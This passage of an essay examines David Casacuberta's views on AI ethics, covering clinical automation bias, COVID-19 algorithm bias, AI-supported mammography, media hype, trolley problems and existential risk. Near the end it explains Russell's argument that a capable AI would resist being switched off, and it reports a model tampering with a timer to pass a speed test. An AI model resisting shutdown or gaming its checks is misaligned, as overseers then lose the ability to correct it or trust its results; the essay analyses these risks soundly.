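These researchers planted errors far more often than a good system would make them, so the results show that doctors defer but not how much harm this does in an ordinary clinic. The results still raise doubts about the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on software, because the doctors in Qazi's trial deferred despite having had training. Casacuberta's insistence on reasons suggests a stronger safeguard, in which reviewers write down their own judgement and reasons before they see the software's answer, so that they have something to compare it with. But this would use up much of the time that automation is supposed to save.

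### Bias in COVID-19 systems

Casacuberta's work on medicine also examines what the software leaves out. The 2023 paper on COVID-19 is mainly an ethical analysis and builds on the same team's systematic search, *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel and colleagues, 2022). The team searched seven databases in March and April 2021 for articles that mentioned bias in software for triage, risk prediction or contact tracing. They found 1,054 articles, read 134 in full, with two reviewers reading each, and kept 16. They then added four that they found by hand.

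Most of the biases in these 20 articles came from how people collected and managed data. Some research teams described their patients so poorly that nobody could tell whom the predictions would fit, and others used records from wealthy hospitals. In one case, software sorted patients from several countries into six groups by age, severity and other illnesses. Two groups came from China and four from the Philippines, so the grouping partly reflected the origin of the records. Delgado and colleagues also found that none of the articles specifically addressed gender bias, and that researchers underestimated social conditions such as income and housing.

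Only seven of the articles in the review dealt with triage or risk prediction, and because the team selected articles that mentioned bias, the review can't show how common bias was. It does show what specialists were looking for in the first year of the pandemic. In the 2023 paper, de Manuel and colleagues recommend involving social scientists and ethicists in the design of such systems. They also discuss a proposal to call a bias bad if it increases unjust differences in health and good if it reduces them. An ethical auditor who adopted that rule could approve a system that deliberately favoured a neglected group, even though a purely statistical check might reject it.

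### Replacing radiologists or equipping them

In *Telos*, Casacuberta accepts as fact that some programs detect tumours in X-ray images more reliably than people do. A health service can then dismiss its radiologists, for what he calls a dubious saving, or give them the software and free them from routine checks to research better ways to detect cancer. He considers this choice political, not technological. Breast screening is a good test of it, and his 2025 article is about breast disease.

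*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI, while in the AI group software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The table adds detection and workload figures from an earlier analysis of the same trial by Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025).

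| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. The benefit to patients is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

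The trial supports giving radiologists AI over having them work without it. It cannot show that giving them AI is better than replacing them with it, because Gommers and colleagues had no group in which software read the mammograms alone. The trial also doesn't settle how hospitals will use the time saved. They could use it for research, as Casacuberta hopes, or to shorten waiting lists, or to leave posts empty when radiologists retire. He is right that this choice is political, but hospitals have more than the two options he gives.

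His preferred option also goes further than the trial in Sweden, where radiologists still read every mammogram. He wants to free them from routine checking altogether. His automation test might allow that, if data are enough to determine whether an image shows a tumour. But in the 2022 paper, Casacuberta and colleagues want a person to make the diagnosis with the machine's help, so somebody would still have to look at the images.

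Routine work may also keep doctors good at spotting the software's mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. If radiologists lose skill in the same way, hospitals that give them AI will need to have them read some mammograms without it.

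## AI hype, prediction and existential risk

### The media and the singularity

Casacuberta's *Auditor ético, una nueva figura en la era de la IA*, the *Telos* essay under another title, opens by complaining about media coverage of AI. He jokes that on Tuesday morning we will hear that machines that learn anything without human help will bring us incredible achievements, on Thursday afternoon a television panel will reveal that machine learning has as many good uses as bad ones, and on Sunday the science supplement will explain how "strong AI" is about to make humanity obsolete. He finds coverage of politics gloomier still, because it presents algorithms as unstoppable and as bringing only injustice, manipulation and surveillance. He wants a middle position that recognises both the dangers and the opportunities of using AI in courts, public health and political communication.

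Studies of English-language newspapers support only part of this. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) examined thirty years of the *New York Times* and found more optimism than pessimism about AI throughout, though worries about losing control of it had grown in recent years. Scott Brennen and colleagues (2018) found that nearly 60% of 760 articles from six British news outlets were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, a kind of story Casacuberta leaves out.

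Casacuberta uses "strong AI" to mean artificial intelligence similar or superior to human intelligence. He thinks it would be irresponsible to develop it without very clear ethical controls, but even more irresponsible to fill books and screens with the singularity when the ethical problems that machine learning already causes seem to attract much less interest. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer keep up. He also rejects utopias in which people hand their most important decisions to a supposedly impartial machine, in the style of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects a singularity by 2045.

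Taken literally, his comparison makes writing too much about an uncontrolled superhuman machine worse than building one, which makes sense only if nobody is likely to build one soon. He does believe that, since he describes most discussion of AI ethics as concerned with problems that are "lejanos e irreales" (remote and unreal).

He is therefore making two claims, and one could be true without the other. One is that people should deal first with harms that are already happening, such as algorithmic injustice. Someone could accept this without any opinion about when strong AI will arrive, because today's harms have identifiable victims and known remedies. The other is that strong AI is remote, which is a forecast and could turn out wrong. Calling the danger "unreal" goes further than either claim and fits badly with his own demand for controls, since an unreal danger would not need them.

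### Trolley problems for self-driving cars

Casacuberta criticizes the best-known debate about self-driving cars, which is about whom a car should kill when it cannot avoid a crash. Should it run over five people at a bus stop to avoid a head-on collision that would kill the driver? Should it hit the old woman or the baby? These are versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. He calls its application to cars the perfect example of a solution in search of a problem. He blames engineers and economists who want to reduce ethics to assigning probabilities, based on what users say they prefer.

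He names no project, but the Moral Machine closely fits his description. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) ran this website, where people from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million choices about who should die in such crashes. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to build a program that could make the decision. It estimated how much weight each visitor gave to features such as the victims' age and number, averaged those weights, and used the averages to choose the outcome in new dilemmas. Visitors tended to spare people of high social status, such as executives, rather than homeless people. This supports Casacuberta's objection, because a common preference can still be unjust. In 2017, a German government commission had already rejected choosing victims by age, sex or other personal features.

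The death of Elaine Herzberg also supports him. An Uber test car killed her in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the safety operator was looking at a phone. The case involved no choice between victims, and Uber's failures were in design, testing and supervision, which an ethical auditor could have examined in advance.

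But the trolley problem has a more realistic version. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, leaving more room protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose that six cyclists and one car occupant would die each year if cars were programmed to leave one metre, and three of each if they were programmed to leave a metre and a half. Whoever sets the gap decides who bears the risk. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2019) call this the statistical trolley problem. Engineers cannot avoid it, so Casacuberta goes too far if he means that they can learn nothing from trolley problems. He is still right that a survey would not settle the matter. Most road users are not cyclists, and averaging everyone's preferences could leave cyclists with most of the danger.

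### Whether anyone can foresee the problems

Casacuberta also has a reason for putting existing harms first that does not depend on when strong AI arrives. He writes that in 2005 practically nobody who talked about web 2.0, meaning websites built on users' contributions, imagined that social networks would become tools for political manipulation. He thinks most ethical problems of AI are just as unpredictable and will take shape as people use it. He therefore considers it more useful to work on problems that have already appeared, and to develop methods for new ones only once they start to make sense.

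The history of algorithmic injustice fits this view poorly. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996) described how computer systems treat groups unfairly twenty years before ProPublica investigated COMPAS. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality had already reported that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had screened applicants with a program that marked down women and people with non-European names. The program did this because its designer had fitted it to human selectors' past decisions. So people understood the problem long before banks and courts adopted machine learning, but too few of them had the job of looking for it.

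His own example is more convincing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who filter their own news would form like-minded groups and become more extreme, but that is different from predicting campaigns that target people using their online profiles. Friedman and Nissenbaum also gave Casacuberta some support, because they described a kind of bias that emerges only when people use a system in circumstances its designers did not expect.

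Waiting also has disadvantages. David Collingridge (1980), who studied how societies control technology, pointed out that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Social networks fit this pattern, because more than a billion people were using them by the time political manipulation became a public scandal.

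*Ètica*, the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's 2022/23 guide to an ethics course for AI students, lists Casacuberta as the contact lecturer. The syllabus includes the pre-mortem, an exercise in which a team tries to find problems before they happen by imagining that its project has failed and working out why. The exercise works best on a particular project with known users, which may be why it is compatible with his doubts about predicting the effects of AI as a whole.

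Casacuberta's book *La era de Casandra* (2021) is also about not knowing, as its subtitle says: *una apología del no saber* ("a defence of not knowing"). In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold the fall of Troy and nobody believed her. The title would therefore suit a book about ignored warnings as well as one about the limits of prediction, and it is not evidence of what he thinks about forecasts of strong AI.

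### Harms that nobody can correct afterwards

Waiting makes most sense when people can repair the damage. A bank that discovers its software is unfair can change it and reconsider the applicants it refused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) objected that this approach fails for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because nobody can learn from such a mistake and do better next time.

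Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains in *Human Compatible* (2019) how AI could cause such a mistake. People give a machine an objective and leave out something that matters to them. If the machine is weak, it does limited harm and its owners switch it off. But a machine cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to prevent that, whatever the objective. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to accept correction. Engineers would have to do this before the machines became powerful.

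The first step of Russell's argument, in which a machine is given the wrong objective, has already happened on a small scale. The American hospital software predicted patients' costs, but doctors cared about how ill the patients were. Researchers could fix the software because it could not resist. The later steps, which are open to dispute, assume that future machines will pursue objectives persistently and become powerful enough to defeat the people overseeing them.

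An example with invented figures shows when waiting is better than preparing. Suppose a loan program will certainly do 30 units of harm before anyone notices and corrects it. Preparing in advance takes resources worth 20 units and has only a 50% chance of preventing the harm, since nobody knows exactly what form it will take. The average loss with preparation is 35 units, 20 for the work and 15 for the harm that may still happen, so waiting is better. Now suppose there is a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster worth 10,000 units. The average loss is 100 units with waiting and 70 with the same preparation, so preparing is better.

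The second result depends on the probability, and below 0.4% waiting is again the better option. The figure of 10,000 may also not be right for an irreversible disaster, and people who think human extinction would be incomparably worse than any other harm would want to prepare even if it were very unlikely.

Casacuberta's word "remote" suggests a different reply, about timing. If the danger is fifty years away, people could wait thirty years, see what the machines are like and prepare then, with a better than 50% chance of success. Early work on AI safety offers mixed evidence for waiting. Many theorists imagined machines with explicitly programmed goals, but later language models learned mostly from text, so some of the early work addressed the wrong kind of system. But Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016) warned that AI systems would find ways to score well without doing the task,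 like a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that a leading model asked to make a program run faster had tampered with the timer instead.

### The singularity in his teaching

The 2022/23 ethics course follows the priorities of the *Telos* essay. Its stated aim is to set aside problems that are still technologically a long way off, such as the singularity and superintelligence, and concentrate on real ethical problems that affect people now. Students learn about biased algorithms, privacy, profiling, ethical audits and "killer robots", which are weapons that select their own targets. The course began shortly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

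Other lecturers have taught the course more recently. Neither Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Ethics* for 2024/25 nor its guide for 2025/26 names Casacuberta, so what they include or omit is not evidence of his views.

Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, an optional course for third-year philosophy students in 2026/27, is a better guide to his current teaching. Casacuberta is the contact lecturer, and Oscar Castro Garcia also teaches it. The ethics section covers the singularity and value alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want). The reading list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, alongside work by critics of present-day technology companies, such as Kate Crawford and Shoshana Zuboff.

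The guide shows that Casacuberta no longer leaves strong AI and the singularity out of all his teaching about AI ethics. This could mean that he now takes strong AI more seriously, but there are other possible explanations. Philosophers have long argued about the singularity, and a lecturer may teach it in order to criticise it. Future engineers also need different things from a course than philosophy students do.

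The same guide is a useful but indirect source on generative AI, software that produces text or images. One assignment is a paper of 2,500 to 4,000 words that students develop with ChatGPT. They have to attach the whole conversation, and part of the mark depends on how well they analyse, add to or correct the software's answers. This fits with his wanting people to answer for what machines produce, though he shares the course with others. His 2023 editorial for *Mosaic*, "Just a little bit of history repeating", takes its title from a 1997 song by Propellerheads and Shirley Bassey. The title suggests doubt about how new something is, but it is too little evidence to attribute a theory of generative AI to him.

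Casacuberta also appears on an advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American organisation that aims to help humanity survive existential risks. Its short biography of him, *Professor David Casacuberta*, describes his research on new media and artificial emotions and contains no statement about extinction or superintelligence. It mentions a handbook on synthetic emotions and sociable robots that he co-edited in 2009, but none of his work on algorithmic bias, so it probably predates the *Telos* essay by about a decade. The foundation has very many advisers, and being one of them does not show that he shares its concerns.

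### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Casacuberta's complaint about books and screens implies that interest in the singularity draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then reported how worried they were about various risks.

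Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about the distant future distracts them from present harms such as biased algorithms.

It does not fully answer Casacuberta, though, because he was complaining about what publishers and broadcasters choose to cover. Readers can worry about both present harms and existential risk, but editors have limited space and foundations have limited budgets, so giving more to one can leave less for the other. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also different from years of exposure to the same story. To test his claim directly, researchers would have to examine whether coverage or funding of work on present harms falls when interest in existential risk rises.

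The EU's AI Act suggests that lawmakers, at least, can address both current harms and longer-term risks. It regulates credit scoring and court software, and it also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, among which its preamble mentions loss of control.

### How remote strong AI is now

When Casacuberta wrote the *Telos* essay, "remote" fairly described what many specialists expected. Katja Grace and colleagues (2018) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. But they also gave a 10% chance of this happening within nine years, and the median researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, a risk few people would ignore. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023,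 the date for a 50% chance had moved up to 2047.

That is more than a decade earlier than the first survey implied. Such a large shift in expert opinion within a few years makes the word "remote" hard to defend, although the date could move back again and researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it.

Waiting thirty years before preparing works only if people know roughly when the danger will arrive, and the surveys suggest that they do not. This weakens the case for waiting until the problem becomes clearer, even for someone who agrees with Casacuberta that biased decisions about loans and bail should come first.
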